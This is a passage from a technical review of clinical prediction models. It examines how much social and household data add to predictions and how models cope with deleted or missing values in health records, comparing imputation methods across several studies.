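Removing the nine social questions lowered the model's AUC of 0.743 by 0.0013. Adding them to a model with only demographic data raised its AUC by 0.0059. At the most favourable threshold, the questions would have identified fewer than three extra people with diabetes per thousand screened. When the researchers applied the models unchanged to the 2024 survey, the social questions again added very little to the AUC (0.0033).

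Even so, several of the answers were clearly related to diabetes. People who received food assistance had 1.34 times the odds of a diagnosis, after adjusting for demographic data and the other social answers. An association of this size does little to separate people with diabetes from people without it. If 12% of people without diabetes received food assistance, an odds ratio of 1.34 would mean that about 15.4% of people with diabetes did too. A model with only this input would have an AUC of 0.517, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

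The largest gain in AUC, from 0.743 to 0.811, came from adding data on healthcare use and other illnesses. Kung and colleagues warn that this gain may be misleading. People diagnosed with diabetes see doctors more often because of it, and kidney disease can be one of its complications, so these data may partly reflect an existing diagnosis. The models with lower AUCs are probably a fairer guide for predicting future diabetes.

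### Predicting homelessness among veterans

Social data helped more when the outcome was social. *Predicting first-episode homelessness among US Veterans using longitudinal EHR data* (Pandey, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the 2016 records of 4,276,403 US Department of Veterans Affairs patients to predict who would become homeless in 2017. The study excluded anyone with a sign of homelessness in the previous five years. Within 12 months, 51,002 veterans (1.19%) had a first recorded episode of homelessness.

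For an outcome this rare, the researchers preferred the precision-recall AUC. This is roughly the average share of flagged patients who have the outcome, as the list grows from the few at highest risk to everyone. Guessing would score 1.19%. An XGBoost model with demographic and clinical data scored 5.43%, and adding nine social and behavioural factors raised this to 6.72%, a relative gain of 24%. The factors included recorded problems with housing, food, work, money and the law, as well as insurance and an index of neighbourhood deprivation.

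This result cannot be compared directly with the Dutch study's because the two measures have different scales. A 24% relative gain in the precision-recall AUC can accompany a small change in the ordinary AUC, which depends on the ranking of all patients rather than mainly those at the top. The full model's ordinary AUC was 0.78. Of the 1% of veterans with the highest predicted risks, 13.8% became homeless, accounting for 11.6% of all cases. Pandey and colleagues do not give these figures for the model without social factors, so it is unclear how many more veterans an outreach team would find by including those factors.

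Differences in how clinics record social problems may have inflated the gain. A veteran counted as homeless if the records contained a homelessness code, a positive answer to a screening question, or use of a homeless service. Most of the social inputs also came from codes that staff had entered. If some clinics record social problems more carefully than others, their patients will have more social codes in 2016 and more recorded homelessness in 2017, even if those patients are no more likely to lose their homes.

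Surprisingly, codes for employment or money problems often lowered the predicted risk of homelessness. The researchers doubt that such problems protect anyone, and suggest that veterans with these codes may already have been receiving intensive support. The model treats a missing code as no evidence of a problem, so the comparison group includes many veterans with unrecorded money problems.

### Individual-level or area-level data

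The table sets the four studies that used the ordinary AUC side by side.

| Study | Social data | Outcome | AUC, social data alone | AUC without and with social data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muizelaar and colleagues | Individual, from registers | Diabetes or cardiovascular disease within five years | 0.691 | 0.728, 0.738 |
| Kung and colleagues | Individual, from a survey | Existing diabetes diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.742, 0.743 |
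| Yang and colleagues, Boston | County | Readmission within 30 days | 0.57 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Yang and colleagues, national | Large postal region | Readmission within 30 days | 0.53 | 0.60, 0.60 |
| *Predictive Analysis of Social Determinants of Health in Posterior Cervical Spine Surgery* | Neighbourhood | Readmission within 90 days | – | 0.646, 0.635 |

The pattern fits the common view that individual-level data help but area-level data don't. There is also a good theoretical reason to expect it, as the earlier housing example illustrates. Of the 1,000 patients in that example, the 20% with unstable housing had a readmission risk of 32%, compared with 12% for the others. A model with only the housing field has an AUC of 0.619.

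Now suppose the hospital knows only where patients live. Half come from an area where 30% have unstable housing and half from an area where 10% do. This threefold difference is larger than the twofold difference that Brignone and colleagues found between the most and least vulnerable areas. The average risk is 18% in the first area and 14% in the second, and the AUC falls to 0.537. Knowing a patient's area reduces squared error by only one-sixteenth as much as knowing the patient's own housing status.

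The real studies are weaker evidence than this arithmetic because they differ in many other ways. There are also exceptions. Kung and colleagues had individual answers, but adding them barely improved their model. Conversely, Muizelaar and colleagues describe an American study with a training set of 123,000 patients with heart failure, in which area-level data significantly improved predictions of death in hospital. A direct test would compare both kinds of data for the same patients. The Dutch team could do this by replacing each patient's income and benefits with neighbourhood averages and retraining the model.

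### Outcome and time horizon

Social circumstances may matter less for outcomes in the next few days than for those in the next few years. Yang and colleagues suggest that a critically ill patient's current condition may be more informative than the circumstances that led to it. Poverty has more time to affect health over the five years of the Dutch study.

It is plausible that social data improve predictions more over longer periods, but there is little direct evidence for this. Yang and colleagues also predicted death within a year, and area-level data again did not improve AUC, even over this longer period. The Dutch team ran the removal test only for the five-year outcome. Repeating it on their ten-year outcome would show whether the gain grows with time.

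In the veterans' data, the absolute gain in precision-recall AUC from adding social factors tended to be larger at longer prediction horizons. Larger absolute gains are expected there because this measure rises as more people have the outcome. In the XGBoost model, the relative gain was higher at nine months (29%) than at 12 months (24%).

The type of outcome probably matters more than how far ahead the model predicts. Recorded housing or legal problems are closely connected with becoming homeless, but only distantly with complications after neck surgery. Whether people already have the illness could matter too. Muizelaar and colleagues cite a study of nearly 10,000 American adults without diabetes in which self-reported social data modestly improved predictions of who would develop it. Kung and colleagues saw a smaller benefit in people who already had a diagnosis, although the two studies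 also used different questions and clinical data.

### How complete the clinical data are

Social data can add more to a model when the clinical data have gaps. In the Dutch records, general practices had measured blood glucose before 47% of entries to the study, body mass index before 28%, and HbA1c, the standard test of long-term blood sugar, before only 3%. If a patient has no blood results, data on income and benefits may supply some of the missing information about risk.

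A low AUC does not by itself mean that social data will help. Without social data, the models for spine surgery and intensive care had lower AUCs than the Dutch model, and so more room to improve, but adding social data did not improve them. Readmission may depend on events that neither clinical nor social data capture, such as an infection after discharge.

The best evidence that the baseline matters is a comparison within one study. When Kung and colleagues added the same nine questions to a baseline model with more inputs, the gain fell by nearly 80%, from 0.0059 to 0.0013. The respondents, outcome and social data were the same in both comparisons, so the difference must come from the other inputs. The Dutch team could make a similar comparison by measuring the gain separately for patients with and without recent blood results.

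### Social information among the other inputs

Models described as built "without social data" often still include some. Kung and colleagues, for example, had already included socioeconomic characteristics and financial access to care before they added the nine social questions. Their result therefore shows that a few more questions add little to data that are already partly social, but it does not show that social information is unnecessary.

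The veterans' baseline included income, education and marital status, which most researchers would class as social data. The 24% gain came only from adding other social factors, so removing all social information might reduce performance more. The studies are hard to compare, even when they report the same measure, because they label social data differently.

Ordinary clinical data can also reflect social circumstances, as earlier admissions did in the housing example. This overlap probably explains much of the Dutch result, where social data predicted the outcome fairly well alone, but adding them to the biomedical data improved performance by only 0.010.

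Overlap between social and clinical data is a poor explanation for the results in intensive care. Yang and colleagues suggest that the health records already captured the information in the county data, but they found no strong correlations between the county measures and patients' laboratory results, severity scores or other illnesses. The county data were also weak predictors on their own, with an AUC of 0.57. The explanation matters in practice because a hospital whose social data overlap with its clinical data may not need more social data for prediction, whereas one whose area-level data are uninformative might still benefit from asking patients about their social circumstances.

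Researchers should always report how well the social data alone predict the outcome. Otherwise, if adding social data to a clinical model doesn't improve its predictions, readers can't tell whether the clinical data already contained the same information or the social data don't help predict the outcome at all.

### Why a high attribution score is not a removal cost

Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Uribe-Díaz and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the small gains above in *Social and Environmental Determinants Show Greater Predictive Attribution than Health Behaviours*. They used 151 features from a national survey to predict how many of 19 chronic conditions each of 12,070 Chileans had, after removing the effect of age. Social isolation, neighbourhood and socioeconomic position together received 64.3% of the attribution, compared with 12.0% for health behaviours such as smoking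 and exercise.

The attribution came from SHAP, which applies the idea of the Shapley value to one trained model's predictions. SHAP takes the difference between each person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. The researchers then averaged the absolute value of each feature's contribution across people and added up these averages within each group of features.

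The 64.3% is a share of the small amount of variation the model explained, which was 11.7% of the variation that remained after age, or 9.0% of all the variation in the number of conditions. Even if attribution divided the explained variation exactly, which it doesn't, the three groups would account for less than 6% of all the variation.

The share attributed to social features also depends on which other variables are in the model. The researchers deliberately left out self-rated health, medication and doctor's visits because these are often consequences of disease. Including them raised the proportion of the remaining variation that the model explained from 11.7% to 25.9%. A clinical prediction model would usually include such variables, so social features would probably receive a smaller share.

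Two groups of features can have similar attribution but differ in how much the model's performance depends on them. Neighbourhood received 20.9% of the attribution and socioeconomic position 20.3%. Yet when Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues shuffled all the features in a group together, the explained share of the remaining variation fell by 2.5 percentage points for neighbourhood and 4.3 for socioeconomic position. The neighbourhood group had 45 features, many of them weak, and the socioeconomic group had 10. Features that push a person's prediction in opposite directions also add to their group's attribution instead of cancelling out. When the researchers let such effects cancel, as in the group scores for hip replacement patients, neighbourhood's share fell to 16.7% and socioeconomic position's rose to 22.4%.

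A model retrained without the neighbourhood data could recover part of the performance lost through shuffling, so never collecting those data would probably lower performance by less than 2.5 points.

When groups of predictors overlap, a group's share of the credit for a model's performance can be much larger than the loss from removing it, as the Dutch results show. Social data alone improve on guessing by 0.191, and adding them to the biomedical data improves performance by 0.010. Their Shapley value is the average of these two figures, about 0.10, and the value for biomedical data is about 0.14. Social data would therefore receive 42% of the credit, although removing them reduces the model's advantage over guessing by only 4%.

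Besides overlap, such gaps can arise when a feature strongly influences predictions but makes them worse. In the spine surgery model, the socioeconomic score was among the top contributors to the predicted risk of readmission, even though adding it lowered the AUC.

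## Experiments that delete data on purpose

Predictions usually get worse gradually when researchers delete scattered values from health records, but they can become several times less accurate when researchers delete a whole group of data that nothing else in the record replaces. Both findings come from experiments that start with known values, hide some of them and measure performance again. Some experiments retrain the model on the remaining data, and others leave it unchanged.

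### Scattered deletions

Bhandari and Tyagi (2026), in *A comparative evaluation of handling missing data points and modalities in electronic health records*, deleted growing shares of the measurements in intensive-care records, including the public MIMIC and P12 collections. They appear to have trained their models on the records after these deletions. In the series below, the chance of deletion depended on the value itself, so the data were missing not at random. The missForest software then filled each gap with a prediction from the other measurements. The figures are AUCs. CoFormer and Raindrop are neural networks for measurements taken at irregular times.

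| Values deleted | CoFormer, MIMIC | Raindrop, MIMIC | CoFormer, P12 | Raindrop, P12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.735 | 0.696 | 0.755 | 0.710 |
| 20% | 0.748 | 0.662 | 0.750 | 0.685 |
| 35% | 0.721 | 0.638 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| 50% | 0.717 | 0.625 | 0.736 | 0.655 |

As deletion rose from 5% to 50%, CoFormer's AUC fell by 0.019 on both collections, while Raindrop's fell by 0.071 and 0.055. The two networks had the same records and filling method, so how much AUC fell depended heavily on the model. None of the four curves drops suddenly. CoFormer's AUC on MIMIC rose at 20% deletion, probably by chance, which suggests that differences of about 0.01 mean little here.

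Across the study, performance fell more when deletion depended on the values than when it was random. Networks that worked directly with incomplete data were generally steadier than methods that had to fill in missing values first, and filling them in distorted the data more as more values were missing.

A model can also keep its accuracy while changing which features it relies on, which makes its explanations hard to trust. *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making* (Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 568 patients with blood in their urine, 201 of whom had bladder cancer. The data had 89 features, mostly proteins and other markers in urine or blood. The researchers deleted 10%, 20% and 30% of the values at random and refitted several standard models and their own classifier, CACTUS, at each level. CACTUS detected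 a larger share of the cancers than the standard models at every level.

After 30% of the data were deleted, CACTUS kept nine of its ten most important features, while LightGBM, a standard method that combines many decision trees, kept six. Among the 130 women alone, CACTUS kept seven. In the full group, importance scores changed less on average for random forest, another tree-based method, than for CACTUS.

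Some of this stability probably comes from how CACTUS scores features. It rates each feature by how differently its values are distributed in patients with and without cancer, and random deletion barely changes that difference. LightGBM selects among features with overlapping information, and losing a few values can change which one it selects. A changed ranking in LightGBM may therefore only mean that two features carry much the same information.

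Even in CACTUS, one feature, exposure to tar from cigarettes, changed rank a lot. It ranked fourth in the original data and was the only lifestyle factor in the top ten. It dropped out of the top ten after 10% deletion, then ranked third after 20% and ninth after 30%. An analyst who saw only the 10% version might have concluded that smoking hardly mattered. Repeating each deletion with different random draws would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

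### Deletions from a single patient's record

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Query, Don't Train*, tested a method that needs no retraining. They gave a language model the record of one patient with type 2 diabetes and let it query a database for statistics on similar patients. The model used these statistics to predict whether the patient would return to hospital within 30 days. If the patient's age was missing, for example, the model searched without it. The researchers deleted features only from the patient's record, not from the database.

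Stoisser and colleagues reported the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged patients who return) and recall (the share of returning patients whom the method flags). F1 fell from 0.70 with all features to 0.67 with 30% of them deleted and 0.64 with 70% deleted. Each drop was smaller than the standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05, although precision and recall also fell each time. They did not delete features for the two trained models in their comparison, so the experiment can't show whether missing features reduce querying's performance less than XGBoost's.

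The scores look too high for readmission. Only about 12% of the patients returned, and at that rate a precision of 0.68 with a recall of 0.73 would correspond to an AUC of roughly 0.84. The best model in the Australian study reached 0.63. More likely, the researchers averaged the score for patients who returned with the score for patients who didn't. Guessing would then score about 0.5, which fits the 0.52 that the language model got without the database. If so, the drop from 0.70 to 0.64 after deleting 70% of the features means the method lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing, a much larger loss than it appears from the raw scores.

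Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Using deep learning to monitor children’s nutritional status for child stunting identification*, also deleted features only at prediction time, from a frozen neural network. The network's five inputs were age, sex, height, weight and body mass index (BMI). For each child in the test set, they picked one input at random and replaced it with zero, which was the training-data average for every input except sex. The AUC fell from 0.961 to 0.946 in an American survey of 3,960 children under five, and from 0.968 to 0.955 in an Indian survey of 9,850.

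This is weak evidence that a screening model can tolerate a missing field. A child counts as stunted if their height is more than two standard deviations below the World Health Organization median for their age and sex, so the outcome is calculated from three of the inputs. Deleting weight or BMI leaves all three intact. Replacing sex with zero changes nothing for children whose sex was already coded as zero. Even height can in principle be recovered from weight and BMI, though a frozen network may not do this.

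In the American data, the network missed 11.7% of stunted children when it had all inputs and 13.9% after the deletions. This average increase could hide a serious problem with one input. If all the extra misses were among the fifth of children who lost their height, the miss rate in that group would have risen by 11 percentage points. Luo and colleagues do not give results for each deleted input. The sample is also odd, because 42% of the American children count as stunted, when the usual figure in the United States is a few per cent.

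### Losing a whole kind of data

The largest drops in performance come from dementia research. In *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) trained five models on 2,111 participants in ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease. They then tested the models, without retraining, on people in three other studies, from Australia, Singapore and the United States. For the deletion test, they selected participants with at least one value for every feature and deleted one group of data (brain scans, cognitive scores or past diagnoses) from all of their earlier visits.

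The models predicted a person's later diagnosis, their score on the MMSE (a 30-point test of memory and thinking), and the volume of their ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks). The table gives results for the model that did best overall.

| Prediction | Group blanked | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| MMSE score, Singapore | Cognitive scores | Average error rose from 2.7 to 6.8 points |
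| MMSE score, all three studies | Brain scans | Error changed by 2% to 6% |
| Ventricle volume, American study | Brain scans | Average error rose about fivefold |
| Diagnosis, all three studies | Past diagnoses | AUC fell by 3% to 10% |
| Diagnosis, all three studies | Brain scans | Little or no change |

The differences may depend on whether other data in the record can substitute for what was deleted. Only scans measure the ventricles, so without scans the model has almost no information about the ventricles. Past diagnoses are easier to replace because the cognitive scores include a dementia rating that provides nearly the same information. Its standard cut-offs separate normal cognition, mild impairment and dementia.

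Part of the jump in the MMSE error, though, came from how the software handled missing numbers, which it replaced with the median from the training data. ADNI participants averaged 27.4 points at their first visit, while the Singapore participants, who came from a memory clinic population, averaged 21.6. Deleting the scores therefore gave many impaired patients a nearly healthy value. The gap between the two averages, 5.8 points, is only one point smaller than the error of 6.8 that followed.

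MinimalRNN, another model in the study, fills gaps with its own running predictions. It was usually worse than the best model, but it predicted MMSE scores better in Singapore when the cognitive data were blank. The patients' diagnoses were also still in the record, and a model retrained without cognitive scores would probably have given them more weight. The cognitive data therefore had a partial substitute, which the frozen model did not fully use.

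One model, a version of the winning entry in an earlier forecasting competition, could not produce some of the predictions. It consisted of several sub-models for different periods since the last measurement, so if a patient had no earlier MMSE score, for example, the software could not select which sub-model to run. A hospital would notice that failure, but it might not notice a plausible score based on the wrong median.

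Bhandari and Tyagi also removed entire types of data. Their models generally performed better without measurements than without clinical notes, probably because notes contain context that measurements lack. A discharge summary describes a completed stay, so losing it may reduce performance more in an experiment than it could at the bedside, where it hasn't been written yet.

Removing a block of data doesn't always make predictions measurably worse. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* describes a test on intensive-care patients that used data from the first six hours of the stay to predict death within 30 days. Neither source measurably improved the predictions, even though the heart-tracing (ECG) inputs had the advantage of also showing whether anyone had ordered a tracing. These results don't contradict the dementia study, since early reports and tracings may add little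 to the vital signs and blood results.

### How well the pattern holds

| Experiment | What was deleted | Retrained? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and Tyagi, Raindrop on MIMIC | 5% to 50% of measurements | Apparently | AUC 0.696 to 0.625 |
| Andrys-Ölek and colleagues, CACTUS | Up to 30% of values | Yes | Nine of the top ten features unchanged |
| Stoisser and colleagues | 30%, then 70% of features | No model to train | F1 0.70 to 0.67 to 0.64 |
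| Luo and colleagues, American survey | One of five features per child | No | AUC 0.961 to 0.946 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Singapore | All cognitive scores | No | MMSE error 2.7 to 6.8 points |

The experiments are consistent with performance declining gradually when deletions are scattered and steeply when an irreplaceable block is removed, but they don't compare the two fairly. The scattered deletions stopped at 20% to 70% of the data, while the dementia study removed all of the most important group of variables. That study also measured performance only with all the scores or none, so it can't show whether the decline would have been sudden or steady if the scores had been removed a few at a time. A fair test would delete the same number of values from the same patients twice, once scattered and once as a block.

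The choice of measure also exaggerates the contrast, because an average error can grow fivefold, while an AUC of 0.90 can fall only to 0.50 before the model does worse than guessing. A 10% fall from 0.90 is a loss of 0.09, nearly a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Zhang and colleagues call the decline in diagnosis accuracy modest, which understates the worst case.

The clearest support for the idea that similar variables can substitute for missing ones comes from Au and colleagues' experiment on artificial data. Removing one of two nearly identical groups of variables did not harm the model's performance, but removing both did. However, they refitted the model after each removal.

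### No test of the social block

None of these five experiments deleted social or household data as a group. No published experiment appears to do this in a trained clinical model and report how much performance declines. The closest evidence comes from the few comparisons of models trained with and without social data, such as Kung and colleagues' removal of nine survey questions. These comparisons provide little evidence about how a trained model performs when the data are missing and it isn't retrained.

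In two of the studies, researchers excluded poorly recorded or social data before the deletions began. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that household wealth, mothers' education and sanitation are important causes of stunting, but left them out because the two surveys defined the variables differently and had different gaps. They also excluded every child with an incomplete record. Andrys-Ölek and colleagues dropped detailed data on exposures and medication because too few patients had them. Both decisions are defensible, but they meant that the researchers tested tolerance of missing data on the fields least likely to be missing.

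The dementia study's best model used social data (marital status and years of education), but the deletion test removed neither. The same research group had found in earlier, unpublished tests with MinimalRNN that adding age, sex, education, marital status and a genetic marker did not improve predictions.

Bhandari and Tyagi deleted notes, which may have removed some social information but also removed everything else in them, so the result can't be attributed to the social information.

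Muizelaar and colleagues could run the missing experiment with little extra work. They already have a trained model that uses register data and a set of held-out test patients. They would need to delete those patients' social inputs and rerun the model once with each common method of filling the gaps. The Singapore result suggests looking for predictions that are consistently too high or too low for poor patients. This could happen if software fills missing incomes with the median from a richer region, even if the AUC hardly changes.

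### Why random deletion understates the harm

Random deletion spreads missing values evenly, while real gaps tend to cluster in the same patients and the same fields. If researchers randomly delete 30% of the answers about rent and, separately, 30% of those about food, about 9% of patients lose both. If a nurse skips the whole page for 30% of patients, the same share of answers is missing, but 30% of patients lose both.

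Hospital records often lack whole types of data. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (2025) describes 20,000 adults who left a Boston hospital alive after their first recorded admission. About 76% had some clinical text on file, 6.8% had a usable chest X-ray, and 6.5% had all four kinds of data in the study. An experiment that starts from complete records would exclude more than 90% of these patients. The rest may be as unusual as the patients in the CARMEN test.

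Random deletion also doesn't reproduce the link between whether patients answer a question and what their answer would be. In the earlier housing example, the frozen model treats a blank as "stable". If researchers delete 30% of the housing answers at random, 60 of the 200 unstably housed patients lose their answer, and the model predicts about 10 readmissions too few. If instead half of the unstably housed patients and a quarter of the others leave the question blank, the overall share of blanks is still 30%, but 100 unstably housed patients have no answer. The model then predicts 16 readmissions too few, so the random test would have missed 40% of the shortfall.

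Bhandari and Tyagi found that performance fell further when deletion depended on the values, which modestly supports the same conclusion. The support is modest because they chose how deletion depended on the values, and in a real hospital the link between missingness and values could be weaker or stronger.

Random deletion can make missing data look worse than they are, because it creates gaps without the information that real gaps often carry. *The Missing Indicator Method* (2022) reports that adding missingness indicators improved predictions from hospital records with natural gaps and from nearly all the other naturally incomplete datasets in the study. A model trained on real records may therefore do better with a real gap than a random-deletion test suggests, as long as the hospital's recording habits stay the same. If they change, it may do worse than the test suggests, as in Groenwold's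 simulation.

### More realistic deletions

Researchers can answer part of this objection by deleting data the way hospitals lose them. The simplest improvement is to delete whole forms instead of single fields, so that all the answers from one screening page disappear together. Researchers can also delete data more often for some patients than for others, using the completeness rates from an audit such as Cosmos. Like copying another hospital's gaps, these designs cannot reproduce a link between whether an answer is missing and what it would have been.

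Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, dealt with the shortage of complete records by generating an artificial complete dataset from the incomplete records of a children's intensive care unit. They then deleted values from it to create the test datasets. This let them know every deleted value without restricting the test to the few real patients with nothing missing. But the artificial values come from patterns among the recorded ones, so if families who never answered a question differ from similar families who did, the artificial dataset won't contain that difference.

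When the answer itself affects whether it is missing, researchers can at least test a range of assumptions. In the housing example, they could keep the share of blanks at 30% and vary how many unstably housed patients have blank answers. The shortfall would range from 10 readmissions if blanks were random to 32 if every unstably housed patient left the question blank. A hospital would have good reason to find out the true pattern if it could tolerate a shortfall of only 12, but would not need to if it could tolerate 32.

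To measure how missing social data affects a model's predictions in practice, researchers would have to question the patients whom staff did not ask. O'Leary and colleagues' study in Chicago came close, because research staff put the same questions to inpatients whom nurses had already screened. With the same design on a ward where many patients go unscreened, researchers could run a frozen model twice for each patient, first with the research answers and then with whatever the hospital had recorded. The difference would show how much that hospital's gaps and errors worsen the predictions, without simulated deletion. Measuring this effect for readmission would take far more than the 413 patients in Chicago, since only a minority of patients return and only some of those have a need that the hospital failed to record.

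## Comparisons of methods for handling missing values

In most tests on health records, simple methods of handling missing values predict about as well as elaborate ones. Many elaborate methods also cannot fill gaps in one new patient's record, only in a large research dataset. Digitale and colleagues stress that a hospital has to run the same steps on old records to build the model and then on each new patient in real time. Tsvetanova and colleagues therefore argue that developers should first decide how the hospital will handle missing values once the model is in use, and let that guide how they develop and test it.

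### How the methods work

Dropping every patient with a missing value is the most common method in published prediction models, according to research that Digitale and colleagues cite. This can discard most of the data, as it would with the 11 social questions in Cosmos. Developers can instead drop the incomplete variable, which keeps every patient but loses any information the variable could add.

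Filling blanks with a constant keeps both the patient and the variable. The constant is usually the mean or median for a numeric variable and the most common value for a categorical one. For categorical variables, developers can also treat "missing" as another category. If the patient has an earlier measurement, the software can carry that value forward.

Another option is to add a missingness indicator for each incomplete field. The software still has to fill in a value, but the indicator lets the model adjust its prediction for patients whose value is missing.

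Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) predicts each incomplete variable from the others:

1. Fill every blank with a rough starting value.
2. Take one incomplete variable, fit a model that predicts it from the other variables, and replace its filled-in values with random draws based on that model.
3. Do the same for every other incomplete variable, and repeat the cycle until the results settle.
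4. Run the whole process several times to produce several complete datasets.
5. Fit the prediction model to each dataset and average the predictions.

MICE is hard to use on a new patient. Hong, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, note that the standard software does not store the models it fits in steps 2 and 3. A hospital would have to add the patient to the original training data and rerun the process, and privacy rules may prevent it from accessing those data. Digitale and colleagues found this approach computationally infeasible, and Muizelaar and colleagues found multiple imputation unworkable with their more than 550 features. QRISK3, a British score for cardiovascular risk, is a compromise. Its developers used MICE, but the finished score replaces missing values with an average for the patient's age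 and sex.

Models built from decision trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, can handle missing values without having them filled in first. When a tree splits patients by a variable, the software tries sending all patients missing that variable down each branch and keeps the choice that reduces the error more. New patients missing that variable then follow this default branch.

Mercaldo and Blume proposed fitting a separate model to each pattern of missing values. This avoids imputation, but a dataset can have too many patterns to leave enough people for each model. In one of Hong and colleagues' datasets, 77,175 people had 9,505 patterns of missing laboratory tests, an average of about eight people per pattern. A new patient whose pattern did not occur in the training data gets no prediction unless the developers add a fallback.

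Generative models learn how the values in a record occur together, then fill in the missing ones with plausible values. In a common design, one neural network fills the gaps and another classifies values as real or filled in. Training the two against each other improves both.

Developers can also hide random features from a model during training, so that it learns to predict from whatever remains.

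| Method | What it assumes | What it needs for a new patient |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete patients | Patients with complete records are typical | A complete record |
| Mean, median or most common value | Missing values are near the typical one, or the model can correct for the difference | The stored value |
| Last value carried forward | Little has changed since the last measurement | An earlier value for the same patient |
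| "Missing" category or indicator | A blank means the same in use as in training | Nothing extra |
| Multiple imputation | Values are missing at random | Stored imputation models or the training data |
| Default branch in a tree | A blank means the same in use as in training | Nothing extra |
| Separate model per pattern | Each pattern has enough patients | A pattern that occurred in training |
| Generative model | Usually that values are missing at random, with plenty of training data | The trained network |
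| Random hiding in training | Real gaps resemble the hidden ones | Nothing extra |

### One patient with no household data

This example compares what four of these methods would predict for an 80-year-old woman with an earlier admission on her record and a blank in the household field. It uses the numbers from the housing example, but the incomplete field now records whether a patient lives alone. As before, the field is blank for half of the higher-risk group (here, patients who live alone) and a quarter of the others. The training data contain 280 patients with an earlier admission.

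| Household field | Patients | Readmissions | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Lives with others | 120 | 24 | 20% |
| Blank | 100 | 32 | 32% |

The best prediction for her is 32%, the rate among patients with the same record. A model with a "missing" category gives exactly that.

If the software fills blanks with the most common answer, it enters "lives with others" for all 100 patients. Her predicted risk is then 25.5%, the rate in the merged group of 220.

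With multiple imputation, about a third of the random draws put a patient whose household field is missing in the "lives alone" group, because a third of the patients who answered live alone. Her average predicted risk is 28.6%, the same as in a model with no household field, because the draws depend only on her earlier admission, which the model already uses.

A decision tree groups patients whose living situation is missing with those who live alone, because their readmission rate is closer to that group's than to the rate for patients who live with others. A patient with a missing value then gets a predicted risk of 35%, the readmission rate among the 160 patients in the combined group. A further split could separate the patients with missing values and lower their predicted risk to 32%.

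If the hospital sends a nurse to everyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, she gets a visit with the "missing" category or the tree, but not with the other two methods. But if staff stopped recording households, multiple imputation would give the right prediction and the "missing" category would give one that is too high, as in the earlier example of recording shift.

### Why the outcome cannot fill gaps in use

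Statisticians usually advise including the outcome when imputing training data. Without it, the filled-in values are related to the outcome only through the other inputs, so the imputed variable looks less important than it is. In the example, a model fitted after multiple imputation without the outcome gives patients with an earlier admission a risk of 37% if they live alone and 24% if they don't, when the true risks are 40% and 20%.

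Including the outcome when imputing missing values preserves the association between living alone and returning in the training data, but this method doesn't work for new patients. Among the patients who answered, 24 of the 48 who returned lived alone, compared with 36 of the 132 who didn't return. Software given the outcome would therefore impute "lives alone" for 50% of the returning patients with missing answers and 27% of the others. When a new patient arrives, nobody knows whether she will return, so the software cannot choose between those rates.

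Researchers can overlook this problem if they also use the outcome to fill gaps in their test data. The 100 patients with missing household values have identical records, so no model can rank them better than chance, and the AUC among them should be 0.5. If the software uses the outcome to draw their household values, the AUC will appear to be 0.61, because the filled-in values contain information about the outcome.

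### Tests on clinical records

Digitale and colleagues tested six methods for handling missing values on the records of 886 children put on ventilators in a Californian intensive care unit. The models predicted whether each child would be successfully off the ventilator 12 hours later. The researchers created 300 test datasets by deleting about 10%, 18% or 36% of the values from an artificial complete dataset, in five ways that ranged from random deletion to deletion that depended only on the missing values themselves. They fitted each method to earlier patients' data and then applied it to later patients without using those later patients' outcomes.

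Carrying the last value forward recovered the deleted values most accurately and generally gave the best predictions, but its average advantage was only 1.3%. Filling with the mean recovered the values least accurately, but tree-based models classified patients almost as well with it, perhaps because a tree can separate out a constant that recurs. Mean filling did relatively worse in a linear model, which cannot treat one value differently from the rest. Letting the trees handle missing values directly, without imputation, also worked nearly as well. Multiple imputation with random forests had the highest AUC until the share of missing values reached 36%.

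These results may not apply to social data. Intensive care staff measure most things every few hours, and only 1.4% of the original data had no earlier or later value to copy. Most patients in Cosmos have no answer to a given social question, so there is usually nothing to carry forward, and an old answer may no longer be true. Digitale and colleagues also built their complete dataset partly by copying neighbouring values, which favoured carrying values forward, although carrying forward still did well on values that staff had actually recorded.

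The amount of missing data affected performance more than the reason it was missing. Digitale and colleagues suggest that repeated measurements may have revealed the underlying pattern even when a value's deletion depended on the value itself. If staff ask about housing only once, there are no repeated measurements to reveal such a pattern.

Hong and colleagues compared nine existing methods with their own, MissCVAE. It compresses the recorded values and the pattern of missing values into short numerical summaries and predicts from those, without filling in the missing values. The researchers created 50,000 artificial patients for each of three simulations, in which unrecorded health and lifestyle affected both the outcome and which values were missing. The table shows the error in the predicted risk over time, where lower is better. Researchers can measure this error only in simulations,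 because a real patient's true risk is unknown.

| Method | Same recording as in training | Patterns of blanks not seen in training | Recording changed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete variables | 0.512 | 0.718 | 0.512 |
| Fill with the mean | 0.176 | 0.254 | 0.176 |
| Fill once by regression, without the outcome | 0.167 | 0.231 | 0.166 |
| MICE without the outcome | 0.206 | 0.256 | 0.202 |
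| MICE with the outcome | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.178 |
| Missingness indicators | 0.158 | 0.224 | 0.171 |
| MissCVAE | 0.158 | 0.196 | 0.163 |

Including the outcome made MICE more accurate in all three simulations, but filling missing values with the mean still did slightly better in two of them. The methods ranked patients almost equally well. When recording did not change, concordance (the equivalent of AUC for time until an event) was between 0.742 and 0.750 for every method that kept the incomplete variables.

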